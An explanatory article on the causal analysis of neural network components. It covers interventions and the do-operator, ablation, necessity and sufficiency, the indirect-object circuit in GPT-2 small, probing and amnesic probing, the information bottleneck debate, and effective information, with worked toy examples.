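# Causal analysis of the internal components of neural networks

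## Networks as causal systems that can be intervened on

Causal analysis of a neural network studies what the parts inside a trained network do by changing their values and observing what happens to the output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computation. It is needed because engineers write a training procedure that sets millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody decides what any one weight is for. Testing inputs and outputs often doesn't show how the model works inside. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The model might refuse because of an internal representation of toxicity, or only because the request mentions a particular demographic group. The refusal looks the same either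 way, but the first kind of model is much more likely to behave well on new requests.

### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by its weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A neuron is one position in the list of numbers a layer produces, and its activation is the number in that position while the network processes one input. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A component is any internal part that an analyst can intervene on, from a single neuron to a whole layer.

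Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer then adds to it twice, once from a set of attention heads and once from an MLP block (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer ℓ is

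$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in.

Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger number of neurons, applies the nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original size. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

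Expanded layer by layer, the equation gives the final stream as the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of every head and MLP block. This makes transformers convenient to take apart, because an analyst can delete one head's term and leave the other terms in place. However, later components take the stream as their input, so deleting a term also changes what they compute. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the equation leaves out, also makes each component's share of the final score depend somewhat on all the others.

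A feature is a direction in activation space (the space of all possible activation vectors) that researchers interpret as representing one concept, such as the colour blue. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or millions.

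### Structural causal models and the do-operator

The formal language for all this comes from the theory of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. A structural causal model consists of

- internal variables $V_1, \dots, V_d$, whose values the system computes;
- external variables $U$, whose values come from outside, with a probability distribution $P_U$;
- one function per internal variable, $V_i = f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$, which computes it from its direct causes $\mathrm{PA}_i$ (its "parents") and its external input;
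- a graph with an arrow from every parent to the variables that depend on it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) matches a network to this definition item by item. The inputs are the external variables, the activations and the output are the internal ones, the layers' computations are the functions, and the network's computation graph is the causal graph. The distribution of inputs is part of the causal model because it fixes which behaviour is under study. A head that does nothing on film reviews may do a great deal on arithmetic, so the question of what a head does has a definite answer only when the inputs are specified.

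An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(V_i = v)$, replaces the function $f_i$ with the constant $v$ and leaves every other function unchanged. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a chain of three equations as its standard example, $H_1 = f_1(X)$, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$, $Y = f_3(H_2)$. Suppose $H_1 = 2X$, $H_2 = H_1 - 1$ and $Y = 10H_2$. For the input $X = 3$, the network computes $H_1 = 6$, $H_2 = 5$ and $Y = 50$. Under $\mathrm{do}(H_2 = 0)$, $Y$ drops to 0 but $H_1$ is still 6, because an intervention can change only the variable it sets and those downstream of it.

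Setting a variable differs from merely seeing it take a value. *Dead Salmons* has a toy network that makes the point well. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, and suppose that each comes up half the time. Two internal nodes copy it, $A = X$ and $B = X$, and the output is $Y = A \text{ or } B$. Among the runs in which $A$ happens to be 0, the output is always 0, so an observer who only records activations would find that $A$ predicts $Y$ perfectly. But under $\mathrm{do}(A = 0)$ the node $B$ goes on copying the input, and $Y$ is still 1 half the time:

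$$P(Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = 0, \qquad P(Y = 1 \mid \mathrm{do}(A = 0)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A neural network's causal graph and all its functions are in its code and weights. In most sciences that use causal models, the graph itself is in dispute. An epidemiologist, for example, doesn't know the functions, can rarely set a variable cleanly, and can never observe one patient both with and without the drug. In a network, the result is deterministic once the input and the intervention are fixed, so an analyst can run the same sentence twice, change one activation the second time, and attribute the whole difference to that change. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) states that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about such a model, but objects that these facts, stated as vectors and weight matrices, give people no understanding of why the model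 does what it does.

We still lack a compact account of which parts matter for what, and exact interventions don't automatically provide one. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still study, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which already makes more than 10⁴³ different sets of heads that one could switch off. Even correct measurements can be misread. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, describe how the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still start. Some transistors mattered only for particular games. Jonas and Kording nonetheless called the picture "grossly misleading", because a transistor performs a simple function that has nothing to do with any one game. The measurements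 were correct, but a game's failure without a transistor doesn't show that the transistor's function is specific to that game.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Most claims about a component amount to saying that it is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears when the component's contribution is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Barez and colleagues give a test for each. The test for necessity is to ablate the component and measure how much the behaviour degrades. The test for sufficiency is to run the network on an input that lacks the relevant information, copy in the component's activation from a run on an input that has it, and see whether the behaviour appears.

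The toy network shows that a node can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. The behaviour here is "output 1 when the input is 1". With $X = 1$, setting $A$ to 0 leaves the output at 1 because $B$ is still 1, so $A$ is not necessary. With $X = 0$, setting $A$ to 1 turns the output on, so $A$ is sufficient. The same goes for $B$. If "or" is replaced with "and", each node becomes necessary but not sufficient, because setting $A$ to 0 when $X = 1$ turns the output off, while setting it to 1 when $X = 0$ leaves the output at 0. An analyst who ran only ablations would conclude that neither node matters in the "or" network, and one who ran only the copying test would conclude the same about the "and" network.

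In real networks both properties come in degrees, so an ablation might remove 70 per cent of an effect. They also depend on the set of inputs and, to a large extent, on the value that the analyst substitutes for the original activation.

### The indirect-object sentence

The unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" can illustrate most of the methods. Its natural ending is "Mary", the indirect object, and a plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences like this, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and traced the model's behaviour on them to a circuit of 26 attention heads. The task suits causal work because the answer is a single token and follows a short rule: output whichever of the two names is not the subject of the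 last clause.

The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Here are invented scores for three runs on the sentence, two of which each ablate a different attention head.

| Run | "Mary" | "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Head P ablated | 13.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Head Q ablated | 13.0 | 9.5 | 3.5 |

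Logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a shared constant, and the constant cancels in the subtraction. A difference of 3.5 therefore means that "Mary" is $e^{3.5} \approx 33$ times as probable as "John". Without head P the ratio falls to about 2.7. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect of a component as the measure in the normal run minus the measure under the intervention,

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)),$$

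where $m$ is the measure, $x$ the input, $z_1$ the component's ordinary activation and $z_2$ the value written in. For head P it is 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5.

Head Q has an indirect effect of zero, though ablating it lowered both names' scores by two points. It may well do something useful, such as raising the scores of all names where a name should come next. The logit difference excludes that effect by design, since it measures only the choice between the two names.

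Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7 per cent on the same task, most likely because it uses a stricter standard in which the right name has to beat every other token, not just the other name.

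### From brain lesions to language models

Researchers inferred the functions of brain regions from the effects of damage long before artificial neural networks existed. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost nearly all speech, found damage in the left frontal lobe, and concluded that the region served speech. In the twentieth century Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient H.M., who could form almost no new memories after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes the causal link between damage and deficit as the main strength of this approach. Its weakness is that these cases are not controlled experiments, so the patient may have had other problems before the lesion.

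Artificial networks removed that weakness, and researchers began damaging them almost as soon as they could train them. Sejnowski and Rosenberg, in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, reported in 1987 that their network's performance declined very slowly as they damaged its connections, and that no single unit was essential. Soon after, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Computing this takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they also worked out a faster estimate from the derivative of the error. Researchers now use this shortcut again to search for circuits.

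Psychologists used the same operations to model brain injury. Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, trained a network to map letter strings to meanings and then damaged it. Damage almost anywhere in the network produced the mixture of visual and semantic errors that patients with deep dyslexia make. This supported the network as a model of dyslexia, but it also makes it harder to infer a part's function from the errors that follow when it is damaged. Early studies mostly found that the kind of damage also made little difference. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, later showed that it sometimes matters, depending on statistical regularities in the training data.

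Ablation returned with the large image classifiers of the 2010s. One influential finding was that units responding to a single class of image were no more important to overall accuracy than other units, which suggested that they weren't worth studying. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured accuracy for each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy went from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 per cent and on bedrooms by 15. Both findings are right, because a unit can matter little to overall accuracy and still be important for a few classes. Removing units one at a time can also mislead. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in a small classifier of handwritten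 digits, removing two units together could do more harm than the sum of the harm from removing each alone.

Language models were the last networks to be studied this way. Through the late 2010s, most work on their internals was correlational. Researchers trained classifiers to detect grammatical or other properties in the activations, often without checking whether the model used those properties. Mueller and colleagues date the change to 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to score individual neurons and attention heads for causal importance. This method, from Pearl, measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

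## Why carrying information is not the same as having an effect

Mutual information, class selectivity, and the classifiers that researchers trained on activations in the 2010s all measure how a network's components respond to its inputs. An analyst can obtain all three from recorded activations, without intervening on the network. But they don't show what happens to the output when a component changes, and a component can score high on all three without affecting the output.

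### Measuring how a component responds

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. The uncertainty of a variable is its entropy, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a constant. For two variables,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The mutual information between two variables is zero when they are independent. It is also symmetric, so it can't distinguish a cause from its effect. A neuron with a constant activation shares no information with anything, even if the next layer depends on its value.

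Class selectivity applies to networks that sort inputs into classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activation over the images of each class, took the highest of these averages, $\mu_{max}$, and compared it with the average over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}.$$

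A unit whose activation averages 6 on beds and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1. A unit with a little information about every class has low selectivity, even though its mutual information with the class can be high.

Probing means training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from a component's activations. The usual baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. A probe that beats this baseline shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the later layers may not use that information.

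### Two small networks

Let $X$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let two units copy it, $h_1 = X$ and $h_2 = X$. The output is

$$Y = 3h_1 + 0h_2.$$

Since $h_2$ always equals $X$, it shares one full bit with the input and one with the output, which is 3 when $h_2$ is 1 and 0 when $h_2$ is 0. A probe on $h_2$ would be right every time. But the weight on $h_2$ is zero, so setting it to any value leaves the output at $3X$, while setting $h_1$ to 0 makes the output 0 for every input. The two units have identical recorded activations, so no measure based on those recordings alone could reveal that only $h_1$ affects the output.

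The opposite case uses two independent fair bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One unit copies the first bit, so $h_1 = x_1$. The output is $Y = h_1 \text{ XOR } x_2$, where XOR (exclusive or) gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $Y$ | $Y$ after flipping $h_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

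For each value of $h_1$, the output is 0 in one row and 1 in the other. Knowing $h_1$ therefore doesn't help predict the output, and $I(h_1;Y) = 1 - 1 = 0$ bits. Yet flipping $h_1$ flips the output in every row. Only $h_1$ and $x_2$ together carry information about $Y$, and they determine it completely. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, use the same function to show that scores for individual neurons can be badly misleading.

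The zero mutual information also depends on the distribution of the inputs. Suppose $x_2$ is 1 nine times out of ten. The output is then usually the opposite of $h_1$, and the two share 0.53 bits of information. The network has not changed, and flipping $h_1$ still flips the output every time.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Trained networks have the same problem. Researchers had found many units in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class. Morcos and colleagues tested the natural assumption that these units matter most to the network's performance. They used three networks: a small one for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer one for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer one for the much larger ImageNet collection. They set one unit at a time to zero, measured how much worse the network did on test images, and compared that drop with the unit's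 selectivity.

The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was close to zero (0.095) in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Mutual information with the class was also generally a poor predictor of a unit's importance.

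Zhou and colleagues responded to this result with their class-by-class measurements, in which selectivity predicted the damage to specific classes reasonably well. However, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest accuracy loss in any one class, because many highly selective units were unimportant even by this standard. The paper describes the summed size of a unit's weights as one of the best predictors of importance. This is a property of the unit's connections, which is also where $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ in the first example.

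Amjad and colleagues found that one reason for the negative correlation was ranking neurons from different layers together. They trained dozens of fully connected networks on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and ranked the neurons by mutual information with the class. They then removed neurons cumulatively, since removing just one often does nothing when others duplicate it. When all the neurons of a digit network were ranked together, removing the least informative ones first did more harm than removing neurons at random. The harm was severe in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. When each layer was ranked separately, the result generally reversed, and the least informative neurons became the safest to remove.

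An invented example shows how both can be true.

| Neuron | Layer | Information about the class | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 bits | 10 points |
| B | 1 | 0.2 bits | 20 points |
| C | 2 | 0.5 bits | 1 point |
| D | 2 | 0.6 bits | 2 points |

Within each layer, the more informative neuron matters more, but across all four neurons the relationship between information and importance is negative. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. In the real networks, first-layer neurons detected general features that individually carried little information about the class, but the second layer could not build its class-specific features without them. Ranking neurons from all layers together put these first-layer neurons at the bottom, so they were removed first.

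The layer-by-layer result was clear for networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but weak for networks with S-shaped (sigmoid) functions and for those trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Redundancy also weakens the link between information and effect. In the fourth hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, the 100 highest-ranked neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the network could still classify until about 250 were removed.

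Ablation can't settle whether networks need to develop selective units, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training objective, adding a term that penalised or rewarded the average selectivity of all units. In an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a penalty lowered selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting, and at a high setting accuracy fell to about 25 per cent.

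A network could have reduced the penalty by spreading the same selectivity over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combination of units, and found that its selectivity fell too. So image classifiers can perform well with much less selectivity than they normally learn. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' result, because a network that could have performed well without a bed unit may still rely on one once it has learned it.

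### Removing what a probe finds

For language models the usual evidence came from probes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe into the first step of an intervention. They worked on BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that predicts words from the text on both sides. Their procedure was to

1. train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the activations;
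2. remove from the activations the directions that the probe uses;
3. repeat with new probes until none does noticeably better than guessing the most common answer;
4. let the model predict words from what is left.

Any large change to the activations could do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, the model predicted 94 per cent of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

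| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) | Word accuracy after targeted removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
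| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries correspond to $h_2$ in this experiment. The probes found them with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, against about 59 per cent for guessing, but removing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use them in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is a very small sample.

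Coarse part of speech is the best example of a property the model uses. Targeted removal lowered accuracy by 32 points, and random removal by less than 5. With the words to be predicted hidden, targeted removal lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. In some sentences, the model replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions destroys most of the model's ability whichever directions they are. With the words hidden, random and targeted removal both left accuracy at 4.67 per cent.

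Probes can also point to the wrong layer. When the words were hidden, probes found part of speech most accurately in the last layers, but removing it did the most damage around layer 3 and in layer 12. The removal method is also limited, because it removes only what a linear probe can find. When the words were visible, probes on later layers recovered most of the coarse part-of-speech information after a removal in one of the first seven layers. Removal can also take out other properties that correlate with the target.

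A more recent case comes from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model that Meta released in 2024. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for an internal representation of output entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. They grouped activations by the entropy of the prediction that followed and averaged each group. The averages formed a curve ordered from low to high entropy, so entropy was easy to decode. Then they steered the model by adding a vector to its activations to push them towards a chosen point on the curve. The targets covered a range of 0.93 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. If position on the curve had controlled the output entropy, the entropy would have moved about as far as the target.

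It is to be expected that entropy is decodable, because the model computes its prediction from these activations, and anything that helps shape the prediction also helps an observer guess its entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey used the same grouping method to find a representation of surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's previous prediction. Steering along this representation moved output entropy by roughly the whole range. The contrast between the two results is large, although the surprise test steered less strongly and over more layers.

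### The information plane

The most ambitious use of mutual information was an attempt to explain why deep learning works at all. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treated each layer as a single variable $T$ and plotted it as a point on a plane. One coordinate is $I(X;T)$, the information that the layer keeps about the input, and the other is $I(T;Y)$, its information about the correct answer. According to their theory, a good layer keeps what it needs for the answer and discards the rest, which means minimising

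$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the answer matters relative to compression.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 small networks on a yes-or-no task with 12 binary inputs, or 4,096 possible input patterns. The networks used tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. To calculate how much information each layer carried about the input and the answer, the researchers sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins. Training appeared to have two phases. The layers gained information about the answer for a few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input for thousands more. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of the training procedure and believed it largely explained the networks' success on new data. They also concluded that interpreting single neurons could be meaningless, since a huge number of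 different networks perform about equally well.

However, their measure, mutual information, stays the same under any reversible scrambling of a layer, so a point on the plane can't show which neuron does what. It also depends on the data set, like the 0.53 bits in the XOR example. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel, 2020) objects that success on new data can't depend on scores that change with the input distribution. It proposes effective information, which replaces the data with random activations.

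Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, raised a more basic problem. In a network without noise and with continuous values, the mutual information between the input and a layer is generally infinite, because an exact activation can identify an exact input. Finite estimates come from sorting the activations into bins, which are not part of the network. While the weights are small, tanh activations spread over many bins. As the weights grow during training, the activations move towards −1 and 1, until nearly all of them fall into the two end bins and carry only about 1 bit, which looks like compression. In the same set-up with ReLU, which has no upper limit, the hidden layers showed no compression phase.

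Saxe and colleagues also found that compression was just as strong when they trained on the full data set at every step, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it. Compression was also not reliably linked to its supposed benefit, good performance on new data. Some networks performed well without compressing, and some tanh networks compressed while overfitting. The results did support a modified form of one part of the theory. When 70 of 100 inputs were pure noise, a network lost information about those inputs, but it did so while learning the useful ones, and its total information about the input kept rising.

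Later measurements have been inconsistent. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) uses a different method to estimate the information and reports both phases in a ReLU network trained on digits. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) reports no clear large-scale compression, and the number of phases it finds seems to vary from layer to layer. Because the measured information depends so much on the estimation method, it is hard to base a theory of learning on it.

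### What informational measures are good for

Their main advantage is that they need less computation. One pass through the data yields a score for every component, while ablation needs a separate run for each. Ablating each attention head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs over the data, and testing every pair takes another 10,296.

Probes and recorded activations also suggest where to intervene. Amnesic probing needs a probe to find the directions to remove, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found the surprise representation by sorting recorded activations before they tested it. Two candidates looked promising in the recordings, but only one worked when tested. That is a reasonable success rate for a search that takes little effort, as long as the candidates are then tested.

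Finally, information sets a limit on what a layer can transmit. If $Z$ is a property of the input and the later layers receive only $T$, then no output $\hat{Y}$ that they compute can contain more information about $Z$ than $T$ does:

$$I(Z;\hat{Y}) \le I(Z;T).$$

This is the data processing inequality. Elazar and colleagues rely on the same idea when they treat chance-level probe accuracy as evidence that the model can't be using a property. The argument holds only if $T$ includes everything that reaches the output, so it fails for $h_1$ alone in the XOR network. The probe must also be powerful enough to detect the property. A linear probe given both $x_1$ and $x_2$ can get their XOR right at most three times out of four, even though the two bits determine it.

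## Randomising a whole layer to measure its causal influence

Mutual information can measure causal influence if the analyst randomises the first variable before recording the second. In 2020 Mattsson and colleagues proposed applying this method to a whole layer of a network at once. They wanted to measure, in bits, "what does what" between layers without relying on any data set. The journal version lists Marrow, Michaud and Hoel as its authors.

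### Effective information

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set every neuron in a layer to a random value, drawn uniformly from its range and independently of the other neurons.
2. Let the network compute the next layer's activations as usual.
3. Repeat this many times, often millions, and sort every activation into one of a fixed number of equal bins.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the binned states of the two layers.

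The result is the effective information, or EI, from layer $L_1$ to layer $L_2$:

$$EI = I(L_1;L_2)\ \big|\ \mathrm{do}(L_1 = H^{max}),$$

where $H^{max}$ is the maximum-entropy distribution, in which every combination of values is equally likely. *Consilience in Causation* credits the measure to the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns, who used random perturbations to get beyond statistical dependence.

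In an ordinary run, two layers can share information just because both depend on the network's input. Randomising the first layer rules this out, because its values then come from a random number generator and can affect the second layer only through the connections. In recorded data from the earlier network with $h_1 = X$, $h_2 = X$ and $Y = 3h_1 + 0h_2$, each unit shares one bit with the output. When an analyst sets the two units at random, $h_1$ still shares one bit with the output but $h_2$ shares none, because it no longer matches $h_1$. A randomised drug trial works the same way, since assigning the drug by lot breaks any link between who takes it and who would have recovered anyway.

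### Joint effects and single connections

EI describes a layer as a whole. To see how much of it comes from single connections, Mattsson and colleagues randomise the whole layer, measure the mutual information for each pair of neurons, and add up the results:

$$EI_{parts} = \sum_{i \in L_1,\, j \in L_2} I(i;j)\ \big|\ \mathrm{do}(L_1 = H^{max}).$$

Sensitivity is the same sum with only one neuron randomised at a time, so that the others don't interfere. The others still need some fixed value, and deep_ei, the code that accompanies the paper, sets them to 0. Two differences complete the set:

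$$\phi_{feedforward} = EI - EI_{parts}, \qquad \text{degeneracy} = \text{sensitivity} - EI.$$

Feedforward integrated information is the part of a layer's influence that appears only when its neurons are considered together. Degeneracy is meant to be the information lost because overlapping connections make it hard to work out from the second layer what happened in the first.

Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are random bits and $C = A \text{ AND } B$. $C$ is 1 in one case out of four, and the inputs determine it completely, so EI is the entropy of $C$, 0.811 bits. $C$ is always 0 when $A$ is 0, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when $A$ is 1. Knowing $A$ therefore leaves an average of half a bit of uncertainty about $C$, so $A$ shares 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits with $C$, as does $B$. The table gives all the quantities in bits for this and two other cases, with small rounding differences.

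| Next layer | EI | EI_parts | EI − EI_parts | Sensitivity | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C = A$ AND $B$ | 0.811 | 0.623 | 0.189 | 0 | −0.811 |
| $C = A$ XOR $B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $C = A$ and $D = A$ | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

With XOR, neither input alone shares information with the output, so the whole bit is a joint effect. With copying, EI_parts counts the same bit twice and the difference is negative. Mattsson and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the joint effects are mostly noisy, but here it comes only from duplication. Copying is also an exception to their statement that EI and EI_parts are equal when each neuron receives only one connection, which holds only if no two outputs share an input.

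Sensitivity and degeneracy are harder to interpret. XOR and copying get the same values for both, although their joint effects are opposite. AND's output never changes when one input is held at 0, so its sensitivity is zero. This makes its degeneracy negative, which is odd for a measure of loss. If the held input were set to 1 instead, AND would have a sensitivity of 2 and a degeneracy of 1.189. Real neurons respond more smoothly than logic gates, but their scores also depend on the values at which the analyst holds the other inputs.

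Mattsson and colleagues plot each layer on a "causal plane", with sensitivity on one axis and degeneracy on the other. EI is zero on the diagonal, where the two are equal, and stays the same when both increase by the same amount.

### The most informative weight

For a single connection between two sigmoid neurons, EI rises with the weight and then falls. With a small weight, the second neuron barely responds to the first, and with a very large one, its output is close to 1 for almost any input. EI peaks at a weight of $e \approx 2.72$ for sigmoid, $\coth(1) \approx 1.31$ for tanh and 1 for ReLU. Mattsson and colleagues state these values without deriving them. They conclude that the largest weights may not be the most influential, which complicates the earlier finding that the summed size of a unit's weights is among the best predictors of its importance.

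The ReLU peak may come from the method rather than the function. A ReLU has no upper limit, so a large weight can't saturate it. But deep_ei uses a range of 0 to 10 for ReLU activations in both layers and leaves out samples that fall outside it. With a weight above 1, some outputs exceed 10, which probably explains why the measured information starts to fall there.

### Training on flowers and digits

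Mattsson and colleagues tracked EI during training on two small tasks. The first was to identify three species of flower from four measurements, using the Iris data set. The second was to recognise the digits 0 to 4 in MNIST images shrunk from 28 × 28 to 5 × 5 pixels. The Iris networks had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons, and the digit networks had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5. The researchers trained each network three times from different starting weights and used 10⁷ random samples for each measurement of EI.

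EI changed most when the loss (the training error) was falling fastest. It stayed roughly flat once the networks began to overfit, improving on the training data but no longer on the test data. The tanh and ReLU versions of the digit network behaved broadly similarly. The match between EI and loss was judged by eye from a few curves, but it appeared in both tasks.

The layers of the digit networks moved further and separated more on the causal plane than those of the Iris networks. Many layers gained sensitivity first and degeneracy later. The digit networks also developed more feedforward integrated information. Mattsson and colleagues attribute these differences to the harder task. However, the digit networks were also larger, with 150 connections between their first two layers compared with 20 in the Iris networks. Because sensitivity and EI_parts are both sums over connections, networks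 of the same size would have made a better comparison.

Mattsson and colleagues also trained one digit network with a single hidden layer and another with five, and both were as accurate as the original. The single hidden layer moved a lot on the causal plane, while the five layers barely moved. They conclude that redundant layers add nothing to the causal structure. This is true only in the limited sense that a network trained without those layers does equally well. Each of the five layers lies on the only path from input to output, so ablating any one of them would make the output the same for every image. If a layer barely moves, training has barely changed its EI, but that EI may still be high.

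### Can a data-independent measure explain generalisation?

The larger aim was to explain why networks perform well on new data. Mattsson and colleagues argue that a network's response to future inputs, including ones nobody has defined yet, must depend on its causal structure and not on any one data set.

EI may correlate with generalisation, but it can't determine it. The weights fix the network's output for every possible input, but generalisation also depends on the correct answers and the choice of test inputs, and EI depends on neither. For example, if the task is to copy a bit $A$, a network that outputs $A$ and one that outputs NOT $A$ both have an EI of 1 bit, yet the first is always right and the second always wrong. The same network, with the same EI, can also do well on one test set and badly on another.

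The results during overfitting also count against the idea. EI stayed flat even though performance on the training and test data was diverging, which means the weights were still changing in ways that affected generalisation. *Effective Information*, the documentation of the torch-foresight software library, describes a different version of EI, calculated from the weights alone by treating each neuron's outgoing weights as a probability distribution. In its example, a network without hidden layers, this version does rise slowly during overfitting.

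### Noise, width and bins

The most serious objection is that uniform noise puts the layer into states that it never enters in use. Suppose that ten units all copy the same input bit. On any real input they are either all 0 or all 1, so only 2 of the 1,024 states that an analyst samples ever occur. EI then mostly describes what the network would do in the other 1,022. (Unnatural states also cause trouble for patching, as a later section explains.)

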